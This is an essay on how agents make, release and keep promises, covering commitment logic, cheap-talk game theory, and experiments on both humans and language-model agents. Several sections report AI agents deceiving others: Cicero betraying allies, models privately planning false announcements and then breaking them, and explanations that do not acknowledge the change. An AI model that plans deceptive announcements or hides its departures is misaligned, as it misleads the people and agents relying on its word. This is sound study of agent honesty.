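Agents can also disagree because only one of them knows that a condition has come true. In another example, Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob sees that it is clear and expects her, but she may be in a basement where she can't see the sky. Chopra and Singh's remedy is to require the recipient to tell the promiser when the condition comes true, and the promiser to tell the recipient when it has done the act. If a laboratory sends the supplier's test results only to the buyer, the buyer's agent must therefore pass them on.

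Notices can't settle the race between Bookie's cancellation and Alice's payment, because each party has already notified the other. They must agree in advance which message takes priority. If payment takes priority, Bookie must recreate his commitment when the money arrives. If cancellation takes priority, Alice must release him when she receives his notice. Chopra and Singh find no fundamental reason to prefer either rule, but a buyer has a practical reason to prefer the first, since under the second it may lose its money unless the supplier has also promised a refund. Chopra and Singh also don't consider cheating. If payment takes priority, Alice could read the cancellation, pay anyway and claim that the messages had crossed.

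They prove that their rules always bring the agents into alignment once no messages are in transit and every agent has sent the required notices. No agent has to wait for another's approval. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent.

*Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) found that these results were of limited practical use, because a busy system may always have messages in transit and some networks do not preserve the order of messages. The 2009 logic could also mix up unrelated deals. Suppose a customer pays $12 for one book and $15 for another while the seller's cancellation of the second is in transit. The logic combines the two commitments into one commitment to deliver both books. If cancellation takes priority, the customer can restore agreement only by releasing the seller from both, and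 so loses the first book even though nobody cancelled it.

The revised method gives each commitment a transaction number. A cancellation or release ends every commitment with that number and no others. Messages may now arrive in any order. A test applied to one commitment at a time replaces the requirement that no messages be in transit, and the agents are aligned on a commitment exactly when it passes the test. Chopra and Singh also prove that agents that fall out of alignment will return to it if every message eventually arrives and the agents send their notices. The guarantee covers the strongest commitment in dispute, such as a promise of two books rather than the promise of one book that it implies. *Tosca* (2017) automates part of the work by generating message protocols that support alignment.

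Under the 2015 rules, Bookie's cancellation takes precedence. When it reaches Alice, it removes the commitment from her record, and the two agents are aligned even though Bookie has her $12. A refund promise with the same transaction number would disappear too, so a buyer that uses these rules should get its refund promise under a separate number.

### Who has standing to release a promise

Alignment rules assume that the agents know who can end a commitment. That is less obvious in a team chat, where an assistant may promise to do something for Alice and then hear from Bob that it needn't do it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) uses "standing" for the authority to release a particular commitment. The recipient has standing, and so does anyone the recipient or the operator's policy has authorised. Seniority alone does not confer it, so Alice's manager cannot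 release a promise to Alice by default, but a junior colleague can if Alice has left the decision to him.

The right response also depends on what the speaker says. If Bob reports that Alice no longer needs a room, that is evidence of her wishes, and the assistant should ask her. If he says the room is closed on Friday, he needs no standing to say so, but the assistant should check whether it is. If Alice cancels her request and Bob then says to go ahead, the assistant should ignore him unless he has standing.

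Wei and colleagues tested six language models in a simulated workplace chat. In each episode, a team member asks an assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering 12 monitor arms when a quote arrives. The assistant's promise has the same wording in every version of the task. In most episodes someone then tries to cancel the request, and later an automated message announces that the condition holds. Fifteen cases vary who speaks and how. They were combined with eight kinds of task, three wordings, a short or long wait, and the presence or absence of a policy on cancellation, for a total of 1,440 episodes. Wei and colleagues tuned the experiment on two of the eight kinds of task and report results on the remaining 1,080 episodes.

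An assistant can drop a promise because someone without standing said to, which is a wrongful release, or it can carry out a promise after a valid release. An assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the first mistake but make the second after every valid release, so a test has to measure both. Each cell of the table gives the percentage without a policy, then the percentage with one.

| Model | Wrongful release | Carries out a released promise | Obeys a bystander's "go ahead after all" | Strictly correct |
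|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 → 13 | 67 → 62 | 94 → 89 | 32 → 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 19 → 5 | 53 → 43 | 100 → 94 | 36 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 → 56 | 32 → 25 | 67 → 44 | 25 → 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 → 21 | 4 → 8 | 72 → 11 | 35 → 63 |
| gpt-6-luna | 58 → 24 | 21 → 49 | 72 → 44 | 29 → 49 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 28 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 50 → 81 |

The figures for wrongful release include forgotten promises. Llama dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had tried to cancel, so its 61% wrongful-release rate is probably weak evidence about obedience. The two figures in that column are also not quite comparable, because most of the manager's cancellations count as wrongful only when a policy forbids them.

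Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly failed to act on valid releases. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of episodes where the recipient had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the condition came true a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol almost never did this, but without a policy they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89% and 83% of episodes. gpt-6.1-sol has a much lower average in the table because it usually asked the recipient when a colleague only hinted or when the message came from a bot.

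After Alice cancelled a conditional request, five of the six models usually obeyed a bystander colleague who revived it, and many did so before her original condition had been met.

The one-paragraph policy let only the requester, or someone the requester had named, cancel a request, and required the assistant to check with the requester if anyone else tried. This greatly reduced wrongful release by the two models that had mostly deferred to colleagues, but did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out released promises. It made gpt-6-luna more than twice as likely to carry them out. By contrast, when Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma reasoned before answering, without a policy, they carried out fewer released promises (33% and 9%) but made more wrongful releases.

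These percentages may not carry over to real offices. Wei and colleagues scripted all the other participants' messages, used only English, and let only the recipient answer questions, so a colleague who made a doubtful claim could not explain it. They also ran most episodes only once, and one of the six test tasks was faulty because the assistant had to post an announcement without being given the text. The main findings hold without that task.

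### A ledger of promises

Wei and colleagues then tested what information an assistant needs and found that listing promises without their current status can do harm. In one experiment, they showed the assistant a note after every message naming the promise and the person it was owed to. Wrongful releases by Qwen3.8-27B fell from 64% to 10%. But Gemma carried out 74% of released promises, up from 53%, because the note still listed an "open commitment" after the recipient had cancelled it. When the note also gave the commitment's current status, Gemma's figure fell to 32%.

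Nobody supplies a perfect note outside an experiment, so Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep their own ledger. Each model recorded what it had promised and to whom, and marked each promise as open, released, done or on hold. It could also note who had caused the change. Wei and colleagues left out gpt-6.1-sol, which had never carried out a released promise in the main test.

Without a policy, the ledger cut the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B carried out released promises from 67% to 6%, and Gemma's rate from 53% to 4%. Llama recorded most releases correctly but often did not act on its own entries, and its rate fell only from 32% to 24%. All five models also recorded releases by people who had no standing to grant them, in 42% to 85% of the episodes where such a person spoke, which increased wrongful releases.

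The ledger worked best together with the policy. All five models had a higher share of strictly correct episodes with both than with the policy alone. For an episode to be strictly correct, the assistant also had to tell the recipient when it acted on a delegate's cancellation or a true factual claim. The share rose from 49% to 83% for gpt-6-luna and from 63% to 73% for Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 44% to 48% for Qwen3.5-9B. Only gpt-6-luna's gain was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

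A buyer's agent waiting for goods faces the same risk, since someone at the supplier's firm may tell the supplier's assistant to forget the order. The buyer's agent can reduce the risk by stating in the agreement who may release the supplier, and by asking shortly before the shipping date whether the supplier's assistant still lists the order as open.

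## When a promise nobody enforces can be believed

A buyer's agent may know exactly what a supplier has promised to do and still not know whether the supplier will do it. If no court, penalty or trading platform enforces the promise, the agent has only the supplier's words and what it knows of the supplier's interests, but these are sometimes enough to make the promise believable.

### Why a recipient can always ignore messages

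Every game with cheap talk has an equilibrium in which the talk has no effect, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. Suppose the buyer makes the same decision whatever the supplier writes. The supplier then gains nothing by choosing its words carefully, so it might as well write at random. If it does, its messages contain no information, and the buyer is right to ignore them. This equilibrium exists even when both sides want exactly the same thing, because the argument doesn't depend on the payoffs.

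*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that a firm may ignore a job applicant even when she has no reason to lie. In its example, Sally applies to a firm that has a demanding job and an undemanding one. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. If her ability is high and she gets the demanding job, she receives 2 and the firm receives 1. If her ability is low and she gets the undemanding job, she receives 1 and the firm receives 3. A mismatch gives both of them nothing. If the firm believes Sally, she does best by telling the truth, and she always gets the right job. But there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the firm ignores what she says and gives her the undemanding job, because that earns it 1.5 on average and the demanding job would earn it 0.5. Sally then gets the wrong job half the time.

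Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium, in which the recipient ignores cheap talk, absurd for people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A buyer's agent should do the same, even though ignoring cheap talk would also be consistent with equilibrium.

### When interests partly align

Many speakers are less candid than Sally but would tell only certain lies. Suppose a supplier's spare capacity is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 units, and only the supplier knows the figure. It wants the buyer to believe it has 10 more units than it does, because a slightly larger order is profitable but a much larger one would cause trouble.

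The buyer can't rely on an exact figure, because if the buyer took 10 off every claim, the supplier would add 20. But two vaguer messages can work, "little" for less than 30 units and "plenty" for 30 or more. A buyer who hears "little" expects 15 units on average, and one who hears "plenty" expects 65. Suppose the supplier has 20 units and would like the buyer to believe it has 30. Saying "little" makes the buyer's estimate 15 lower than the supplier would like, and saying "plenty" makes it 35 higher. If the supplier dislikes errors in both directions equally, it truthfully says "little". If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 units or more, no message would be informative.

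The economists Crawford and Sobel established the general result in 1982. As Farrell and Rabin explain it, imprecise messages can be informative if the speaker does not want to exaggerate too much. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the less precise the messages must be.

A supplier's promise to ship needs an extra test that a claim about spare capacity does not. Whether the supplier has spare capacity is already settled when it makes the claim, but it has yet to choose whether to ship, and the buyer's belief may change what it wants to choose.

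### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin ask two things about a statement of what the speaker will do:

- **Is it self-signalling?** The speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if the speaker intends to do it.
- **Is it self-committing?** If the speaker thinks the listener believes it, the speaker wants to do it.

They consider a message that passes both tests highly credible. In their simplest example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and must drive to a restaurant separately. For two equally good restaurants, the payoffs are as follows (Susan's first):

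| | Roberto goes to Eatery 1 | Roberto goes to Eatery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan goes to Eatery 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Susan goes to Eatery 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and she will then want to go there too, so the message is self-committing. If she were going to Eatery 1, she would not want him to believe the message, because she would eat alone. This makes the message self-signalling as well, so Roberto should believe it. Two software agents that have to settle on the same file format are in a similar position.

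Talking can also lead to a better result than following convention. The town has a worse restaurant by the railway station, where each would get only 1 from eating together. If the station is the obvious place to meet, people who cannot talk may end up there. But talk can fail if both speak at once. If Susan announces one restaurant and Roberto the other, each message is credible by itself, but they still don't know where to meet.

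In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who has persuaded the other to cooperate gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. The player also wants the other to believe the promise whatever it plans to do, since the other's cooperation raises its payoff either way. The listener has no reason to cooperate even if it believes the promise, so talk between selfish players should not change what they do.

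### Aumann's stag hunt

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann used a game in which a promise passes one test and fails the other. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, must each decide what to hunt. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
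| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis promises to hunt stag. The promise is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. Aumann nevertheless argued that Calliope should learn nothing from it:

1. If Artemis plans to hunt stag, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, which gives her 9 instead of 0.
2. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, which gives her 8 instead of 7 because she has the rabbits to herself.
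3. Calliope is more likely to hunt stag if she believes that Artemis will.
4. Artemis will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever she plans.
5. A promise that Artemis would make in either case can't tell Calliope what she plans.

*Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* quotes Aumann's claim that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Suppose Artemis has promised Calliope to hunt stag. If Artemis keeps her promise, Calliope gains 1 by hunting stag instead of rabbits, and if Artemis breaks it, Calliope loses 7, so her reliance threshold is 7/8. If Calliope thought before the promise that Artemis was equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits, and she learned nothing from the promise, she should hunt rabbits.

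Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument is strong but suspect that talk would still do a lot to bring about the stag hunt. They compare it with price-fixing. A firm that plans to cheat would still want its rival to agree to the proposal "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine". Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and experiments generally support this caution.

Step 2 is the weak point in Aumann's argument, because it is not clear why Artemis would plan to hunt rabbits. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she does better by hunting stag. She would plan to hunt rabbits only if she expected Calliope to doubt her, or if she had fixed her plan before she spoke. So neither has a reason to hunt rabbits if both expect the promise to work, but the payoffs also allow an outcome in which both expect it to fail and hunt rabbits.

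Experiments give each side some support. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found that players who could not communicate settled on the worse equilibrium, and that communication moved them towards the better one. Communication worked less reliably when players, like Artemis, strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice whatever they did themselves. Calliope should probably give the promise some weight, but it has to raise her probability that Artemis will keep it to 7/8 before she relies on it.

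### What the promiser will want later

Artemis could do better with a conditional promise. Suppose Calliope moves first, Artemis can see what she does, and Artemis says, "If you hunt stag, so will I." Once Calliope has set off after the stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. Artemis no longer has to guess whether Calliope believed her, and Calliope can rely on Artemis's interests instead of her words. Moving in turn doesn't make such a promise believable in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who has seen the other cooperate still gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

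The recipient of a conditional promise should therefore ask what the promiser will want after the condition is met, which can be quite different from what it wants when it makes the promise. When the supplier writes, "If you pay by Friday, I will ship", it prefers a completed deal to no deal. But once the buyer pays, "no deal" is no longer an option, and the supplier does better by keeping the money without shipping. The promise is not self-committing, then, and it is not self-signalling either, because the supplier wants the payment whether or not it intends to ship.

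Now suppose the supplier has already made the goods to the buyer's design and nobody else wants them. Shipping would cost 3, and disposal would cost 5. After payment, the supplier has 57 left if it ships and 55 if it does not, so it ships. A dishonest supplier would still like the buyer to believe the promise, but a buyer that has checked these costs does not need to take the supplier's word. If the buyer is nearly certain that the supplier will want to ship, the buyer's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that a willing supplier can deliver is enough to pass the threshold of 0.6.

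Meeting the condition may also reveal something that changes the promiser's interests. Suppose the parties will exchange goods and money at the same moment, and the supplier writes, "If the tests pass, I will sell you the goods for 60." The goods have an even chance of passing, and other buyers would pay 75 for goods that pass and 25 for goods that fail. The promise comes due only if the tests pass, and by then the supplier can get 75 from someone else. A buyer's agent that instead compares 60 with 50, the average price elsewhere, will wrongly conclude that the supplier will want to sell to it. A promise to refund the buyer if the tests fail has a similar weakness, because it comes due when the supplier has goods that are hard to sell and may be short of money.

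Finally, the promiser may demand better terms when its turn comes to perform. In the original deal, shipping costs the supplier 40. Suppose that after taking the 60, it demands another 50 on delivery. The buyer may agree, because paying 50 for goods worth 100 is better than getting nothing. The supplier then finishes with 70 and the buyer with −10, which is better than losing 60 but worse than never having started. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A buyer's agent that considers only whether the supplier will ship or keep the money would miss it. With the made-to-order goods, the buyer could refuse, because the supplier would lose by carrying out its threat not to ship.

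Promises can reduce hold-up among people even when nobody enforces them. *Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) describes an earlier study by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which investors relied on their trading partners' promises to behave reasonably, and the promises reduced hold-up.

### Why people keep costly promises

A purely selfish person would not keep a promise that costs money to keep and nothing to break. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested how people behave by pairing students in California for a single game. Player A chooses In or Out. If A chooses In, player B decides whether to roll a die.

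| What happens | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Out | $5 | $5 |
| A chooses In, B does not roll | $0 | $14 |
| A chooses In, B rolls | $12 with probability 5/6, otherwise $0 | $10 |

Rolling costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B chose not to roll or rolled a 1. A's reliance threshold is 0.5, because In pays A more on average than the $5 from Out only if B rolls more than half the time. In a second version, Out paid each player $7, which raised the threshold to 0.7. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message.

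| | Out pays $5, no messages | Out pays $5, B can write | Out pays $7, no messages | Out pays $7, B can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B chooses to roll | 44% | 67% | 25% | 49% |
| A chooses In | 56% | 74% | 23% | 47% |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 8% | 31% |

Letting A write to B instead had no clear effect. Much of the benefit came from promises, many of them conditional, such as "If you choose in I'll roll." Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll chose to do so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. But one B who wrote, "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word", did not roll.

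An A who relied on promises would have done well on average. After a promise, B rolled 75% of the time in the $5 version and 83% in the $7 version, above the thresholds of 50% and 70%. The 75% and 83% figures are rough because each comes from only 24 promises.

The promises were informative because many of the Bs who did not roll had not promised to. Of the 52 Bs who rolled, 38 had promised to, compared with only 10 of the 39 who did not. The other 29 who did not roll could have made the same promise at no cost. If they had, and had still not rolled, only 38 of 77 promises (49%) would have been kept, which is below A's threshold in either version.

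Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expected. Let *q* be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll, so B believes A expects 10*q* dollars. If *g* measures B's sensitivity to guilt, not rolling is worth 14 − 10*gq* to B, and B rolls when this is less than 10. For a B with *g* = 0.6, a promise that raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the value of not rolling from 11 to 9.2, so B rolls. This B's promise is self-committing because guilt makes B want to keep it once B thinks A believes it.

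As the theory predicts, Bs who rolled thought that A expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from B, they put A's expectation at 73% on average, compared with 45% among Bs who did not roll. Charness and Dufwenberg concede that the decision could instead shape the belief, because a B who has already decided to roll may assume that A foresees it. Concern for reputation seems a less likely explanation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove worry about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

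### The promise or the expectation?

People might also keep promises simply because they have given their word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated this motive from guilt about expectations. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs before a computer chose one of each pair to decide whether to roll, with payoffs like those B and A faced after In. Half of the deciders then got a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners didn't know they had been switched. Partners who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not they had been switched.

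These were the results for deciders who had promised to roll:

| Decider's partner | Decider's estimate of partner's confidence (0 to 1) | Decider rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person the decider had made the promise to | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner who had a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Deciders kept their own promises far more often than other people's, although their estimates of what the partner expected were not significantly different in the two cases. A stranger's promise raised those estimates but had almost no effect on whether the decider rolled. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word.

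Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) varied the chance of a switch between 25% and 75%, which changed what partners could expect even when no switch took place. The results supported Vanberg's explanation. But Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) changed expectations with an unreliable random device and found that promisers did care about disappointing people.

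The type of promise may explain some of the disagreement. As Di Bartolomeo and colleagues point out, Vanberg's students exchanged messages before either knew who would decide, so they often made promises to each other and may have felt bound by an informal agreement. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, only B made a promise. When Di Bartolomeo and colleagues added partner switching to that game, with 226 students in Rome, the results supported the explanation based on expectations.

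Ismayilov and Potters have argued that promises don't make people more trustworthy, and that cooperative people are just more likely to make them. Such sorting can't fully explain Charness and Dufwenberg's results, because it would affect who made promises but wouldn't raise the total share who cooperated from 44% to 67%. Still, if cooperative people make more promises, a promise is evidence of cooperation even if it has no effect on the person who makes it.

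A buyer dealing with a human supplier can act on both explanations by telling the supplier that it is counting on the goods and by getting the promise from the person who will decide whether to ship.

### What carries over to artificial agents

These experiments do not justify assuming that an artificial agent will keep 79% of its promises. They measured students' willingness to give up a few dollars or euros to keep a promise. Those who did probably acted out of guilt and because they liked keeping their word. A program that maximizes its owner's earnings has neither motive unless its designer built in an equivalent or it acquired one in training. Language models may have picked up some human habits from the human writing they learn from, but only experiments on the models can show how far these extend to keeping promises.

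An AI agent may also lack the restraint of the 29 students who could have lied. A program can send the same promise to thousands of buyers, whatever it intends. If it sends the promise regardless of its intentions, the promise should not change any buyer's estimate of *p*.

The person or program that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it. A supplier's agent may promise to ship, but its owner or a newer agent that has replaced it may decide whether to do so. In Vanberg's experiment, the students who made the decisions gave almost no weight to promises that someone else had made. An owner may feel more responsible for its own agent's promises than a student did for a stranger's, but the buyer should still find out who will decide.

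The self-committing test also applies to AI agents, because it depends on what the promiser will prefer, not on why. Suppose the supplier's agent is programmed to subtract 45 from the score of any action that breaks a promise. It would gain only 40 by keeping the money instead of shipping, so it ships. The penalty has the same effect as guilt. But the buyer can't confirm that the penalty exists by asking the agent, since a supplier whose agent had no penalty would also want the buyer to believe that it did.

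## How language-model agents treat announcements that do not bind them

AI agents have made and broken agreements in the board game Diplomacy, where players form and betray alliances as they compete to take over the map. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes an early bargaining program whose software did not let players go back on a deal, so a player who was promised support could count on it. In 2022 Kramár, Eccles and colleagues published a study of negotiation and honesty in Diplomacy-playing AI. That same year Meta presented Cicero, a program that made deals with human players by message and could break them. Meta described Cicero as largely honest and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally, but *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that examined transcripts of Cicero's games, found that it betrayed its allies once they stopped being useful.

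Cicero was built to play one game, which rewards betrayal. A supplier's agent is more likely to run on a general-purpose language model, and researchers have begun to test whether these models do what they announce.

### Announcements that the researchers assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six one-round games with three to five players. The model read the rules, what it had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements, and then chose an action. Announcements did not directly affect payoffs, and players did not have to follow them.

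| Game | Choice | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The players split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay at home | The bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers give up a small gain, but everyone loses heavily if nobody volunteers |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Nobody gets any fish if the catch exceeds three per player |
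| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | Contributions grow by half, but everyone shares them equally |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward |

On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

The researchers assigned every possible announcement, including foolish ones, so the 56.6% should be compared with the rate for an agent that ignored its own announcement. Such an agent would depart from it half the time in the games with two options and five times out of six in the games with six, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's results fit this pattern in all six games. The average model was only about ten points below 66.7%, so the announcements seem to have had little influence on most models' choices.

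Some departures also helped everyone. Suppose three players share the lake, which can support a catch of nine. One has announced a catch of 2, and the others have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and get nothing. If the first player catches 1 instead, the lake survives and all three are better off. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures by who would gain if the other players did as they had announced:

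| Type of departure | Player's own payoff | Result for the group | How often models departed this way when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

In many win-win cases, the recipient would happily release the promiser from its promise. The recipient should worry about the selfish departures, and the average for these hides large differences between models. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish every time it had supposedly announced the cheap one. Llama-3.3-70B did so in only a minority of cases, and whenever it had supposedly announced the expensive dish, it ordered the cheap one. Some "sabotage" may have been a failed attempt to gain. For example, a player that had announced it would volunteer may have held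 back in the hope that someone else would.

Shi and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.1, to read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures and rate how far each one acknowledged the change. In 54% of departures, the explanation either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. This share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano, and was above half for only four of the nine models. These counts support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that most models usually broke their announcements without showing any awareness of doing so.

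A model's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that it didn't consider it, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning". In one published example, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping to its announcement and catching no fish, but its recorded catch was five. This looks more like an error than a decision to cheat.

### Whether an assigned announcement is a promise

None of the models had chosen the announcement it was accused of breaking. Telling a person that he announced something does not oblige him to do it if he never committed to it. Even a model that had written "I will catch 2 fish" might only have been stating its plan at the time, not promising to follow it.

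Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. If the models had written their own, a model might have rarely departed from its announcements only because it was good at choosing ones it would want to keep. Shi and colleagues add that a model willing to depart from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own too.

That last step is doubtful for people, since the students in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises much more often than other people's. It is harder to judge for language models, because the prompt did not reveal that the researchers had chosen the announcement. At least one model treated the announcement as its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned an announcement of zero fish, caught five and explained that it had announced zero "to encourage others to catch more".

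Studies differ on how often models break announcements they write themselves. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studied groups of models that decided how many tokens to contribute. Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as a promise to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them. The other models broke their promises at about a tenth of that rate or less. In the second study by Shi's group, models broke nearly half of the announcements they had written.

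Assigned announcements resemble one practical case, in which a supplier replaces its agent and the new agent finds in its records a promise that it never made. The 56.6% figure is a reason for the buyer to ask the new agent to confirm the order, though it does not estimate how often such an agent would fail to ship.

### Announcements that the models wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a group of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then took turns making public announcements, and each chose its action after seeing all of them. After every round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

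The study tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in single-model and mixed groups. It ran 20 trials for each of 126 combinations of game and group. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in single-model groups. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those breaches that were already in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
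|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 27% (98%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 99% (100%) | 37% (74%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 10% (28%) | 54% (89%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 66% (87%) | 62% (44%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 88% (95%) | 20% (92%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 25% (75%) | 0% |

The rates run from 0%, for Claude in Weakest Link, to 98.6%, for Llama in El Farol. Each model varied greatly from game to game, but none covered that whole range, contrary to how Shi and colleagues describe it. A buyer therefore learns little about a supplier's agent from a general honesty score. The buyer needs to know how the agent behaves when the incentives resemble those of the deal.

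About 79% of the breaches in the table were already in the agent's private plan, so the announcement was false when the agent made it. The remaining breaches may include sensible adjustments to what the others announced. For example, an agent that plans to go to the bar, says so, and then hears four others say the same has a good reason to stay at home.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may not reveal what produced a model's choice. The prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. And the rules in both studies gave the models the goal of maximizing their own payout. A company might well give its purchasing agent a similar instruction, but the results don't show what the same models would do if also instructed to keep their word.

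### More honest, but not always more cooperative

Some agents became more truthful with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5%, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. Other rates stayed high, such as Llama's in El Farol, or increased, such as GPT-5.2's in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which rose from 10% to 33%.

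By the last round of Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents had similar records for honesty but contributed different amounts. GPT-5.2 agents were contributing almost nothing and saying so, while Claude agents had gone from contributing nothing to contributing about two of their five tokens. A player who needed contributions would have been much better off with Claude.

The contrast is even sharper in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3 if all order cheap and 10 − 8 = 2 if all order expensive. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets a dish worth 5 more and pays only a fifth of the extra cost of 6. The switch gains that diner 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 and costs each of the others 1.2, so a selfish diner always orders expensive.

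GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements at almost the same rate in this game, 97% and 98%. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap option, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents announced the expensive option, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each. It isn't clear why Llama agents would hide their generosity, but their companions did better than they would have if everyone had kept their announcements. A recipient should record both how often an agent breaks its announcements and in which direction.

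Neither study compared these groups with groups that could make no announcements, so neither shows whether talking changed what the agents did. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) made that comparison with four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a game, and in half the trials each agent sent a one-sentence message before acting. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents also cooperated more often when they could send messages, although talk shouldn't have that effect on selfish players.

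Much of the improvement came from Qwen and Granite, which without messages switched actions in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Lorè and colleagues measured how steadily the agents acted, not whether they did what their messages said. Still, a non-binding message can evidently influence the model that sends or reads it.

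### When the agents run on different models

Shi and colleagues then mixed the models. When one Llama agent joined four GPT-5.2 or four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, it did badly:

| Four other agents | Llama's place in the order of announcements | Llama's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | First | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Claude | First | 0.02 | 2.62 |
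| Claude | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 |

A lone Claude agent among GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00, the same as the others. All of them ordered the expensive option in every round. At first they announced that they would order the cheap option, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one.

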